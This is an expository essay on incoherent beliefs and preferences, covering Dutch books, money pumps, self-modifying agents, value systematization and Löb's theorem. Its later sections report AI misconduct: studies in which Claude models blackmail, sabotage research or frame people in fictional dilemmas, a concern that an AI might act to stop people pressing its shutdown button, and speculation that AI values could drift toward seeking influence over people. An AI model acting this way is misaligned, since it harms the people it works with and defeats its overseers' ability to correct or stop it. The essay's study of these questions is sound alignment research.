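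In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, the philosopher Jason Konek doubts that the size of a possible Dutch book is the right thing to measure, arguing that it is a poor guide to how well a person's credences direct her actions. This seems right. The chair might be open to a loss of £1 on a question that makes no difference to her recommendations, while an error of one percentage point in a doctor's credences might lead her to give the wrong dose.

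### Losses from a planned change of mind

A person whose credences are coherent today can still lose if she plans to revise them badly. Suppose a doctor is 50 per cent confident that a drug works and thinks a trial is equally likely to go well or badly. She would be 90 per cent confident after a good result and 30 per cent after a bad one. Her average confidence after the trial would therefore be 60 per cent, ten points higher than it is now.

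1. A bookmaker pays her £50 for a ticket that returns £100 if the drug works.
2. He also bets her £30, at even odds, that the trial will go badly.
3. If it goes well, he sells the ticket back to her for £90 and loses his £30 bet.
4. If it goes badly, he sells it back for £30 and wins £30.

He makes £10 either way, but only because he knows how she will react to each result. De Bona and Staffel note that nobody can construct such a scheme against an agent whose plans are unknown.

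Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate the most that an opponent can extract in this way. Let D be the distance between an agent's present prediction and the average of the predictions it expects to make after the evidence arrives. For a yes-or-no question, D is the difference between two probabilities, so the doctor's D is 0.1. Under betting rules that limit liability, an opponent can be certain of taking at most D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth. That is about 9 per cent for the doctor and at most half for any agent.

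De Bona and Staffel suggest that incoherent people should plan to respond to evidence without adding to their possible sure loss. In their example, Jane and Clara each give 0.4 to "A and B", 0.4 to "not-A and B", and 0.9 to B, although the first two should add up to the third. If they learn B, Jane plans to give A 0.5 and Clara plans to give it 0.3. Both would then be coherent, but only Jane's plan fits their earlier view that A and not-A were equally likely if B was true.

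Reason and colleagues define coherence locally, for a particular question, history and piece of future evidence, and test whether local failures lead to worse decisions. Their test programs choose which data to collect next, using formulas for the value of new data that always agree if a program is coherent. In 1,000 simulated environments, two of these formulas disagreed on 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on which of eight programs used them. The loss from a disagreement depended on how accurate the program's predictions were and was unrelated to how incoherent the program was.

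In a simpler experiment, one incoherent program collected worse data than it would have by choosing at random. Making its predictions coherent over a small random sample of the available data recovered most of the loss. This supports local coherence as a practical aim, at least where the sample represents the choices an agent will face. Both experiments concern prediction, and there is no agreed way to measure the accuracy of an agent's moral views.

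### Looking for victims of the money pump

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and intransitive choice described a real person being repeatedly exploited through intransitive choices among three or more options.

They also searched for research on preference reversals, in which a person's choices conflict with the prices they set. Someone might choose lottery A over lottery B, yet price A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, give her A in exchange for B, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people who made such reversals lost anything as a result.

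People in these four experiments mostly learned quickly. In one, reversals halved from 33 per cent of choices after three rounds of trading and fell below 5 per cent after nine. In another, they disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of 54 participants. In a third, they fell from 55 to one. In the fourth, reversals stayed as frequent as before, but their average cost fell by 39 per cent.

Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. They add that this lack of evidence does not show that incoherence is harmless, since researchers may have assumed the harm and never measured it.

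The experiments give little reason to expect that people will correct their moral inconsistencies through experience. Participants lost their own money and saw the loss within minutes. But when the hospital adviser pays too much to save one life, people she never meets die as a result, and she gets no sign that her two prices caused their deaths.

Making people's beliefs more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate either. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all economists, about the reliability of a screening test for prostate cancer. Arkes and colleagues report that the consistency of their answers had zero correlation with their accuracy, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another experiment, with more than 800 participants, people whose choices were inconsistent over time earned more on average than those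 whose choices were consistent. These results concern medical facts and money, but they are a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of good judgement in general.

### What a trader could take from shoppers

Economists have estimated what a money pump could extract from ordinary shoppers, without anyone having to run one. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced the measure in 2011. Suppose a woman buys bread and apples for two weeks:

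| | Price of a loaf | Price of a bag of apples | What she buys | What she spends | What the other week's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 1 loaf, 2 bags | £5 | £4 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 2 loaves, 1 bag | £5 | £4 |

Each week she pays £1 more for her basket than the other would have cost. If she prefers it by at least that much, a trader could charge her £1 in the first week to swap the second basket for the first, and another £1 in the second week to swap back. He would take £2 of the £10 she spent, so her money pump index for this cycle is 20 per cent.

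Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the grocery purchases of 494 households over 26 weeks. At least one such cycle appeared in the purchases of 396 households, for which the index averaged 6.1 per cent. That average covered only cycles of up to four purchases, because there are so many longer ones. With 25 shopping trips, more than a trillion cycles of ten are possible.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, found a way to include cycles of every length. The method draws random orderings of a household's shopping trips, extracts a set of cycles from each ordering, and weights them to correct for short cycles turning up more often. The average was 6.07 per cent, almost exactly the old figure. Individual households ranged from about 0.5 to 28 per cent.

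Of the 396 households, 395 had a cycle of only two purchases, so a trader who compared two baskets at a time would have found an inconsistency to exploit in nearly all of them. The same trader would have missed the chair's contradiction.

The index measures a share of the spending within a cycle, not of the household's whole budget, and the loss is hypothetical because nobody took the money. The index also assumes that tastes stayed the same. A family that bought more apples for guests in a week when apples were expensive was not irrational. The study is about groceries and prices, and offers no direct evidence about moral judgement.

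### Losses that fall on other people

Public spending on safety resembles the adviser's problem much more closely. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 life-saving measures in the United States, ranging from medical treatment to pollution control. They estimated that the country spent about $21 billion a year on these measures. They calculated that moving the same money to the measures that saved the most lives per dollar would have prevented about 60,000 more deaths a year, roughly doubling the number prevented.

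This is the adviser's mistake on a national scale. Arkes and colleagues would not have found it by searching for money pumps and Dutch books, because it involves no trader. It comes from many separate agencies rather than one agent with conflicting preferences, so it does not show that any official was irrational. But a government is responsible for all its agencies, much as the hospital's board is responsible for both the ward and the budget.

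The calculation assumes that every death counts equally and that officials could move the money freely. The first assumption is a moral one, but the adviser's defence of keeping faith with a particular patient does not cover most pollution controls, which protect people whom nobody can identify in advance. If officials accept a far higher cost per life saved under one such rule than under another, they need a different reason, and sometimes they may have none.

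In court, too, someone else bears the loss. Arkes and colleagues describe a study in which 27 legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and 127 advanced law students read realistic files on two rape cases that depended on DNA evidence. Some received the reliability of the test as conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a person who was not the source would match. Others received the same information as counts, such as how many of every 100,000 people who were not the source would match.

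| | Probabilities | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who correctly estimated the chance that the defendant was the source | 13% | 68% |
| Students who did | 1% | 44% |
| Professionals who voted guilty | 45% | 32% |
| Students who voted guilty | 55% | 33% |

A defendant's chance of conviction should not depend on which of two equivalent forms an expert witness uses. Arkes and colleagues reject coherence as a general standard of rationality, but they think consistency matters here because people have a right to equal treatment under the law. Inconsistency here harms the defendant, so the amount a judge could lose to a Dutch book would be a poor measure of what is wrong.

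### Betting against language models

Researchers can test an AI system for incoherence far more thoroughly than they can test a person, because they can ask it thousands of questions in separate sessions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models on 100 occasions, giving a model 60 days of a stock's returns and asking for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. The ranges overlapped in known ways, so a standard optimization method could find the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit.

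In one case, a model gave a stock a 40 per cent chance of a small fall, a 38.33 per cent chance of a small rise, and an 81.67 per cent chance of one or the other. The last number should have been 78.33 per cent, the sum of the first two. A trader who bought the first two bets from the model and sold it the third would have made just over a penny per £1 staked, whatever the stock did.

Average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2p per £1 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9p for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), unlike the more coherent economists in the cancer study.

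Most of the further tests used GPT-OSS-120B. Its incoherence fell almost to zero when it received all fourteen questions in one session, which recalls Cherniak's point that people repair inconsistencies among beliefs they have in mind together. Irrelevant remarks increased the incoherence, in some cases tenfold. One of the most harmful was a note from someone who knew little about forecasting but whose gut feeling was 70 per cent. Averaging several answers to each question helped only slightly, because 95 per cent of the answers were identical every time. The incoherence came mostly from stable disagreement between answers to different questions, not from random noise.

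Dragonevskiy's tests of four smaller models show the difference between local and global coherence more clearly. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit was close to zero. But when one question asked for yes or no in Russian and its counterpart asked for true or false in English, a trader could buy at one price and sell at the other. The average guaranteed profit per £1 was 15p against the smallest model and 6p against the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but far from coherent about the heights of mountains.

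Dragonevskiy suggests how ordinary training can produce this pattern. Suppose two authors contributed equally to a model's training text, one asserting a claim and the other denying it, each in a recognizable style. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of, say, 0.7 in the first author's style and 0.3 in the second's. Both numbers are correct predictions of what an author would write, but they are a poor basis for advice because the style of a question is no evidence about its answer.

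A model's preferences can also be coherent in one respect and not in another. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different risks and returns. The models' choices were almost perfectly free of cycles, so the dean's scheme would have earned little from them. But how strongly a model favoured an investment could change when the investment was moved to a different place in the list or when a clearly worse third investment was added.

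These tests covered forecasts, facts and investments, and none included a moral question. A model that is coherent about stock returns might still give a patient's family and a finance director incompatible advice.

Dragonevskiy also tried to remove the incoherence by training a small model with a penalty for every guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. Half the runs in the first experiment failed. Some models avoided losses by giving everything a probability of one half, and others became confident and consistent but inaccurate. A second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. The trader's average profit across the two formats was then 4.1p per £1, compared with 11.6p for models trained only on the facts, and accuracy on new factual questions was 85 per cent, compared with 83.

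## Whether an agent would rewrite itself to be more coherent

Dragonevskiy decided that a small language model should become more coherent. An agent that could edit its own mind would have to make that decision itself, guided only by its present attitudes. People can change themselves a little, for example by going to bed early if they know they are cruel when tired, or by practising a new habit until it sticks. A program that can edit its own code might be able to change itself much more.

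A feature of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent would not prefer to change it, given the chance. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say in *Understanding Trust* that such a feature "tiles", because it repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. They treat an agent as a series of moments, each making one decision. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance, and a feature tiles if earlier moments trust later ones. This trust depends on which changes are possible. For example, someone who would refuse a drug that made her braver might want one that stopped her smoking.

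### Agents with no reason to change

The simplest theorem in *Understanding Trust* concerns an agent that chooses a policy at the start, specifying what to do in response to anything it might observe. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its initial beliefs. Some of the policy's actions may be self-modifications, which force the agent to make particular choices later.

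For any policy π, eff(π) is the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. Suppose that under π, a robot solders its circuits today so that it will refuse a bribe next week. Under eff(π), the robot only pretends to solder them and refuses the bribe anyway.

The theorem assumes that the world is fair, in the sense that policies with the same outward behaviour are equally good:

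if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[U | π₁] = E[U | π₂]

Here E[U | π] is the utility the agent expects from following π. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy m that includes self-modification. Since eff(m) includes none, eff(eff(m)) = eff(m).
2. By the fairness assumption, m and eff(m) have the same expected utility.
3. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

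The conclusion can fail in an unfair world. If a benefactor paid £1,000 to anyone who had brain surgery, however they behaved afterwards, the agent would have a reason to have the surgery.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every choice, so the agent makes no later decisions that it would need to trust. No limited reasoner could do the calculation, and the beliefs it held before doing much thinking might be too arbitrary a basis for choosing a lifelong policy. They therefore prove further results for an agent that chooses one action at a time. These results need extra assumptions, because such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Earlier work on agents that rely on proof ran into an obstacle called Löb's theorem.

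In one example, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80 per cent confident that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green $2. It may therefore press red both times and get $5, whereas it would get $10 if it rewrote itself to press green.

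An agent can also be coherent at every moment and still want to change. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that goes by its updated credences will refuse. If it foresees this, it has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss to be disposed to pay.

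All these results are about agents that maximize expected utility. They do not cover agents with fragmented beliefs or incomplete preferences, so they do not show that such an agent must want to become a maximizer. Some incoherent agents might be content to stay as they are, even if every perfectly coherent agent would be too.

### The pizza committee

John Wentworth and David Lorell have an argument that applies directly to incomplete preferences. They imagine themselves as a committee of two that orders pizza and swaps one pizza for another only if neither member objects. Suppose they value the toppings like this:

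| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Both committee members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. The committee therefore has incomplete preferences, with the same structure as those of the official who could not rank a vaccine programme against a hospice with either 19 or 20 beds.

The kitchen is equally likely to send them mushroom or anchovy. If mushroom comes, the waiter will offer to swap it for anchovy, and John will veto the swap. If anchovy comes, the waiter will offer pepperoni, and David will veto that. The table gives each man's expected utility, before the pizza arrives, for every way of responding to the two offers.

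| Plan | What they eat | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Mushroom or anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |
| Accept only the anchovy | Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only the pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With their vetoes, John and David end up in the first row. If they agree beforehand to waive both vetoes, John's expected utility rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5. From then on they always take anchovy over mushroom and pepperoni over anchovy, like a single agent with a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, since an agent with them can gain by completing them.

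Both men benefit from waiving both vetoes whenever the chance of mushroom is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, both can still benefit if they always waive one veto and waive the other only some of the time. If the chance of mushroom were 10 per cent, for example, John could always allow the anchovy while David allowed the pepperoni one time in ten, and both would be slightly better off.

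However, the argument does depend on three premises:

- Each man vetoes one offer at a time, comparing only the two pizzas in front of him.
- They have the same beliefs about which pizza is likely to come.
- They can make a contract that neither can break.

If John is 80 per cent sure that mushroom will come and David is 80 per cent sure that anchovy will, each expects to lose 0.4 by waiving both vetoes, and no partial waiver would attract them both. If instead John expected anchovy and David expected mushroom, the deal would look even better to them than when they agreed. The contract has to bind them because one of them will regret it. If mushroom arrives, John would rather keep it than let David have his anchovy, and David has no reason to sign if he expects John to back out.

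### Planning ahead with the same preferences

Thornley replies that the committee loses because of its veto rule, which is only one way of acting on incomplete preferences. Wentworth normally takes a lack of preference between two options to mean that the agent will not trade either for the other. Thornley and Petersen take it to mean that the agent may choose either. Their reading suits the official better, since being unable to rank a hospice against vaccines gives her no reason to keep whichever she has.

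Suppose a single agent has the committee's incomplete preferences and compares all four plans before the pizza arrives. Refusing both offers is worse than accepting both by John's numbers and by David's, so she rules it out. She may choose any of the other three, and if she accepts both offers she gets everything the contract would have given her.

Her preferences need not change. If a waiter offers her mushroom or anchovy the next day, she may take either, and adding a free drink to the mushroom need not make her prefer it. The committee has to take the anchovy if its contract is still in force. She also doesn't need a contract because, unlike John's plan, hers never requires her to accept something she ranks lower.

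She does have to remember the plan, because if she kept mushroom whenever it came, as the fourth plan allows, and anchovy whenever it came, as the third allows, she would again refuse both offers.

Even an agent with cyclic preferences may be able to protect herself by planning. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses Chrisoula Andreou's view that disorderly preferences can be rational, but that people who have them must sometimes choose against them to avoid defeating their own purposes. An agent who can do this has less reason to rewrite her preferences. Gustafsson would say that acting against them is irrational, so Andreou's view depends on rejecting his account of how a rational agent plans.

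### How far the gaps would close

Petersen's choice rule can still make an agent act as if she had completed part of her ranking. For example, once the official has given up the 20-bed hospice for the vaccines, she must refuse an unexpected offer of the 19-bed hospice, even though she cannot rank it against the vaccines.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves limits on how far this can go. If the unexpected choices involve only outcomes that were already available, the agent never has to fill a gap. If new outcomes appear, we can sort all the outcomes into classes so that she can rank any two in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices she faces, she will always be free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. The official's outcomes form two classes, hospices and vaccine programmes, so she will always be free to choose between the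 best of each.

These proofs assume that the agent's preferences are transitive, that the relation of being rankable is also transitive, and that no chance events intervene. For choices the agent foresees, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument that a plan the agent was free to reject does not reveal a preference.

Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion to the beginning, because once an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though it had a complete ranking that favours the plan. He was thinking of Thornley's proposal for AI systems that do not resist being shut down. If such a system picked a plan in which nobody pressed its shutdown button, it might then work to stop people from pressing the button.

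Petersen's example is a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still does not prefer hay. If we put it back where it started, it might go to the water. Petersen also notes that Thornley's proposal has further conditions to keep the system from interfering with the button.

Wentworth is right that someone who has to live with a powerful machine should care about what it does, whether or not it was free to do otherwise. But his objection gives the machine no reason to change its preferences, because the machine can get the benefit of the contract from the plan alone. The argument from dominated outcomes therefore does not show that the machine would rewrite itself.

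An agent may have other reasons to fill a gap in its preferences. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Even if he knew exactly how much he could contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, he might have no preference. Tossing a coin would still seem wrong, though it would be fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. Wang thinks people can often reach a preference in such cases by deliberating, without learning any new facts. This gives the student a reason to settle one important comparison, but not a reason to rank everything.

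A complete ranking may also fail to resolve any moral question. The planner in a self-driving car typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one score, with weights that engineers have tuned in test scenarios. As Wang points out, nobody claims that those weights express a defensible ethical judgement. The planner's ranking has no gaps for a money pump to exploit, but only because its designers had to choose some number for each weight.

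### Delegates for rival moral theories

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an idea he had been developing with Toby Ord for how a person can decide what to do when she is unsure which moral theory is true. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what the parliament decides.

Suppose she divides her credence equally between a theory that gives most weight to honesty and promises and one that gives most weight to saving lives. Two questions come up at her hospital: whether nurses may mislead patients to free beds a little sooner, and whether to break a promise to build a memorial garden and spend the money on treating sepsis. The honesty delegates oppose both proposals, and the lifesaving delegates support both. Winning the first vote is worth 10 to the honesty delegates and 2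 to the lifesaving delegates. Winning the second is worth 2 to the honesty delegates and 10 to the lifesaving delegates.

If a coin toss breaks each tie, each side expects to get 6. But if the honesty delegates give up the garden and the lifesavers give up misleading patients, each side gets 10.

For these two questions, the parliament now acts like one agent who adds up the two theories' scores. More generally, if delegates share the same factual beliefs and may agree to lotteries, any deal that cannot be improved for one delegate without hurting another maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Delegates inside one person's head can share beliefs more easily than John and David can, so Wentworth and Lorell's second premise is easier to meet.

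But the weights come from bargaining and depend on what else is on the agenda. If nobody had proposed misleading patients, the honesty delegates would have gained nothing by giving up the garden, and a coin toss would have decided what happened to it. A parliament that bargains again whenever new questions arise can therefore settle the same question differently each time. The delegates' preferences merge into one lasting ranking only if they bargain once, about everything, and cannot reopen the deal.

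An agent who is unsure which moral theory is right has a good reason not to let the theories' delegates make a permanent contract. If she later hears an argument that cuts her credence in one theory from 50 to 20 per cent, that theory's delegates should lose seats, but the contract would leave her acting on the old weights. Some delegates may also refuse to bargain. A delegate who thinks that lying is always wrong may refuse to allow even one lie, whatever the others offer in return.

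A narrower agreement can remove much of the waste. The hospital adviser wasted £2,000 by booking the sepsis team and then cancelling it, and delegates for her two sets of values would both prefer to keep that money. They could agree on a procedure for expensive treatments, such as the panel with a reserve fund, without agreeing on what a life is worth.

### Absorbing old values into simpler ones

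Bargaining leaves the rival values in place, even if it settles how they combine. Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes a process that could replace them. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to see them as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. For example, someone who values honesty, kindness and loyalty for their own sake might become a utilitarian and decide that they matter only because they increase welfare, in which case she would lie whenever lying increased it.

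Ngo thinks an agent that rewrites itself to be more coherent is balancing simplicity against conservatism, the wish to preserve its existing values and goals. Utilitarians put a lot of weight on simplicity. An environmentalist who combines separate worries about rivers and forests into one concern for nature gives up less of their existing values than a utilitarian does.

The same pressure towards simplicity can make values narrower. A person who begins by valuing friendship in general may end up caring mainly about a few friends. If an agent has merged nine of its ten values into one, it may see dropping the tenth as a further simplification.

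Ngo worries that this might happen in advanced AI systems. A system that had learned to value emotional connections with people and looking trustworthy might come to value influence over people, which covers both. But systematizing can also go well. A system that valued obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would want under ideal conditions.

A commenter on *Value systematization* objected that nothing forces an agent to rewrite its values to be more coherent. Suppose a woman values honesty, kindness and loyalty for their own sake. If a simpler value agrees with them in every case, switching to it would change nothing. If it sometimes disagrees with them, her present values give her a reason to refuse. She might use the simpler value as a quick guide, but she would check it against the three she cares about.

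Ngo replied that her old values may be too vague to check against. They may not determine what she should do when honesty conflicts with kindness, or when it is unclear what counts as lying. Ngo added that a capable mind would probably try to correct the parts of its thinking that do not make sense.

This gives her a reason to do something about the conflicts, but she doesn't have to adopt a simpler theory. Another commenter suggested adding exceptions, such as a rule that kindness wins in a certain kind of situation. Chess players do something similar when experience teaches them more and more exceptions to the rules they learned as beginners. Adding exceptions would make her values more coherent but less simple. To explain why she would systematize them instead, we have to suppose that she also cares about simplicity enough to give up some of what she valued before. Simplicity can't be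 all she cares about, since the simplest set of values is an empty one.

Ngo acknowledges that the idea is speculative, and that AI systems may systematize their values less than people do. People rarely try to derive their taste in food from a single principle, and their urge to derive their morality from one may be unusual.

Suppose the adviser decided that only the number of lives saved matters, and that loyalty to a patient is useful because it keeps the public's trust. She would then have one principle for both rooms, but she would be willing to abandon a patient whenever nobody would find out, which is a serious loss by her values at the bedside.

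### Which fragment decides

Suppose the adviser could take a pill that would make her current values guide her in every setting. In the budget meeting, she has a strong reason to take it. By her values there, each £500,000 treatment she approves on the ward gives up four lives that the money could have saved, and the pill would stop her from approving such treatments.

On the ward, she cares only about the patient in front of her. She has no reason to take the pill if his treatment is not at risk of being cut, but she does if she expects to vote against the treatment at the next meeting. If she takes the pill on the ward, she will stop considering the strangers whom the money could save.

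In Demski and colleagues' terms, when she is in the meeting she does not trust herself on the ward, and the reverse may also be true, so her divided values are not reflectively stable. But the two versions of the pill would turn her into two different people, each of them coherent, and neither would want to change back. An outlook's reflective stability is therefore no evidence that it is right. Similarly, Ravi could have made his beliefs about taxes coherent by dropping either of them.

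More thinking may not help her choose, because her fragments differ in what she wants and not only in information.

She could make it a rule to change her values only in ways she approves of both in the meeting and at the bedside, after reconsidering on different days. This would probably exclude both versions of the pill. It might allow the panel and the reserve, since she could accept them in the meeting as a limit on spending and at the bedside as a fair hearing for her patient.

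The rule would also protect her from a mistake she could not undo. If she overspends this month, her values in the budget meeting can still give her a reason to object, but after she takes the wrong pill, no part of her would object. Someone who accepts 100 moral principles and expects about five to be wrong should be reluctant to erase the attitudes that might help her find out which.

### What training does to a model's values

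Developers can already change a language model's values by training it, although the model does not choose the changes. Their experiments can show whether a value learned in one kind of situation spreads to others.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions 22 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples and measured the size of each set in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads.

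| Extra training | Approximate size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

None of the advice involved the AI itself being tempted, but training on it worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases like the test. It also led to less misconduct on a separate, broader audit than training on those cases did. The model had evidently learned something from giving advice that carried over to its own actions.

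The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. As one step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

The effects of training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also generalised, cutting the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. This is evidence of a kind of stability, but the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not test whether the values would survive training that pushed against them.

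Other results look more like fragmentation. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think?" Kutasov and colleagues found that gap even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that never resorted to blackmail in their tests. An access table for such a model might need one row for each way of addressing it.

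Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because *Teaching Claude Why* describes the methods that generalized best, and ordinary demonstrations of good behaviour did much worse. Neither account establishes that a model has systematized its values in Ngo's sense. A low rate of blackmail could come from one broad principle or from many separate habits, and behaviour alone may not reveal which. The model's written reasoning may not reveal it either, since Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

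The effect of training on a model's other values also depends on what the model has already learned. In another experiment, Anthropic first taught models one of two specifications, documents that set out different values, and then trained them all on identical examples of preferences about cheese. The models then expressed different preferences about art, transport and politics, each in line with the specification it had learned. The same cheese training strengthened whichever values a model had learned first, much as the adviser's pill would.

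## Self-trust in a reasoner that tolerates contradiction

An agent that can rewrite itself has to decide whether to trust its new version's conclusions. Suppose a hospital's dosing program gives a dose only after proving from its axioms that the dose is safe. The program could replace itself with a faster version that uses the same axioms and rule. Checking all the new version's doses in advance would mean doing the work the replacement is supposed to take over, so the program needs a general proof that every dose the new version gives will be safe.

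Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013, calling the old version the parent and the new one the child. The parent can prove that if the child gives a dose, the axioms prove that dose safe. To conclude that the dose is safe, the parent must also prove that whatever its own axioms prove is true. If the parent is consistent and reasons classically, it cannot prove this for every dose.

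### Löb's theorem

The obstacle is a theorem that the German mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. Graham Priest explains it in an essay for Inference (2021). Let T be a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □A mean "T proves A", which T can express by using numbers as codes for proofs. The theorem is:

if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

In other words, T can prove that a proof of A would guarantee A only if T can already prove A.

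Now let A be "a hundred times the usual dose is safe". To approve the child in general, the parent must prove □A → A for this dose as well as for sensible ones. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that the huge dose is safe. If its axioms also imply that the dose is lethal, they are inconsistent.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences.

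1. Assume that T proves □A → A.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves what L is equivalent to, which is □L → A. It also proves □L, because T can verify its own proofs. Putting these together, T proves A. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □A.
3. From steps 1 and 2, T proves □L → A.
4. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. With step 3, it proves A.

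If A is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that T can prove its own consistency only if T is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The parent could build a child with weaker axioms, since a strong system can prove that some weaker ones are sound. But that child's own child would have to be weaker still, and the chain would have to end after finitely many generations. Other classical workarounds restrict what an agent can trust itself about. The discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* mentions a "consistency waterfall", in which an agent trusts its own soundness only for Π1 goals, which have the form "every number n passes a certain mechanical check". "No patient ever gets a lethal dose" has roughly this form, but "every patient eventually gets treatment" does not.

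### Arithmetic with gluts

*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)* proposed keeping general self-trust and tolerating contradictions instead. An index of forum posts, *Tiling Agents*, dates it to April 2015. The forum post only linked to the draft, so readers have to piece the proposal together from the five comments preserved on the page, some of them by the draft's author.

The draft combines arithmetic with the Logic of Paradox (LP), in which a statement can be both true and false (a glut). The resulting system, PA⋆, proves □A → A for every statement A, yet the author maintains that it does not prove every statement. Löb's theorem must therefore fail in PA⋆, since otherwise it would prove everything.

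Curry's paradox helps explain how self-trust fails. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then nurses ought to poison the tea". Suppose C is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and its condition is met, so nurses ought to poison the tea. This shows that if C is true, nurses ought to poison the tea. That is what C states, so C is true, and nurses ought to poison the tea. The argument has the same structure as Löb's proof, with "true" in place of "provable".

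Both arguments need modus ponens, the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". In LP, "if A then B" means "not-A or B", so modus ponens amounts to disjunctive syllogism and fails when A is a glut and B is only false. So even if C is a glut, it doesn't follow that nurses ought to poison the tea. The draft considers this explanation for the failure of Löb's theorem, but suggests it is more likely that the logic lacks a suitable self-referential sentence. Priest's explanation is better, because Gödel's construction supplies such sentences in arithmetic.

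The parent also needs modus ponens to apply its general statement of trust in PA⋆. It can prove "if PA⋆ proves that this dose is safe, then the dose is safe", and it may find that PA⋆ does prove this. But modus ponens is not valid in LP, so the parent still cannot conclude from these two premises that the dose is safe.

A stronger kind of "if" would allow modus ponens. But Curry's paradox returns if this "if" also allows contraction, the inference from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". The draft suggests using the conditional of a related logic called RM3, but its truth table allows both modus ponens and contraction, so the paradox would return. Giving up contraction might work. Priest points out that logicians have hardly studied arithmetic without contraction, and suspects that many standard results would become unprovable.

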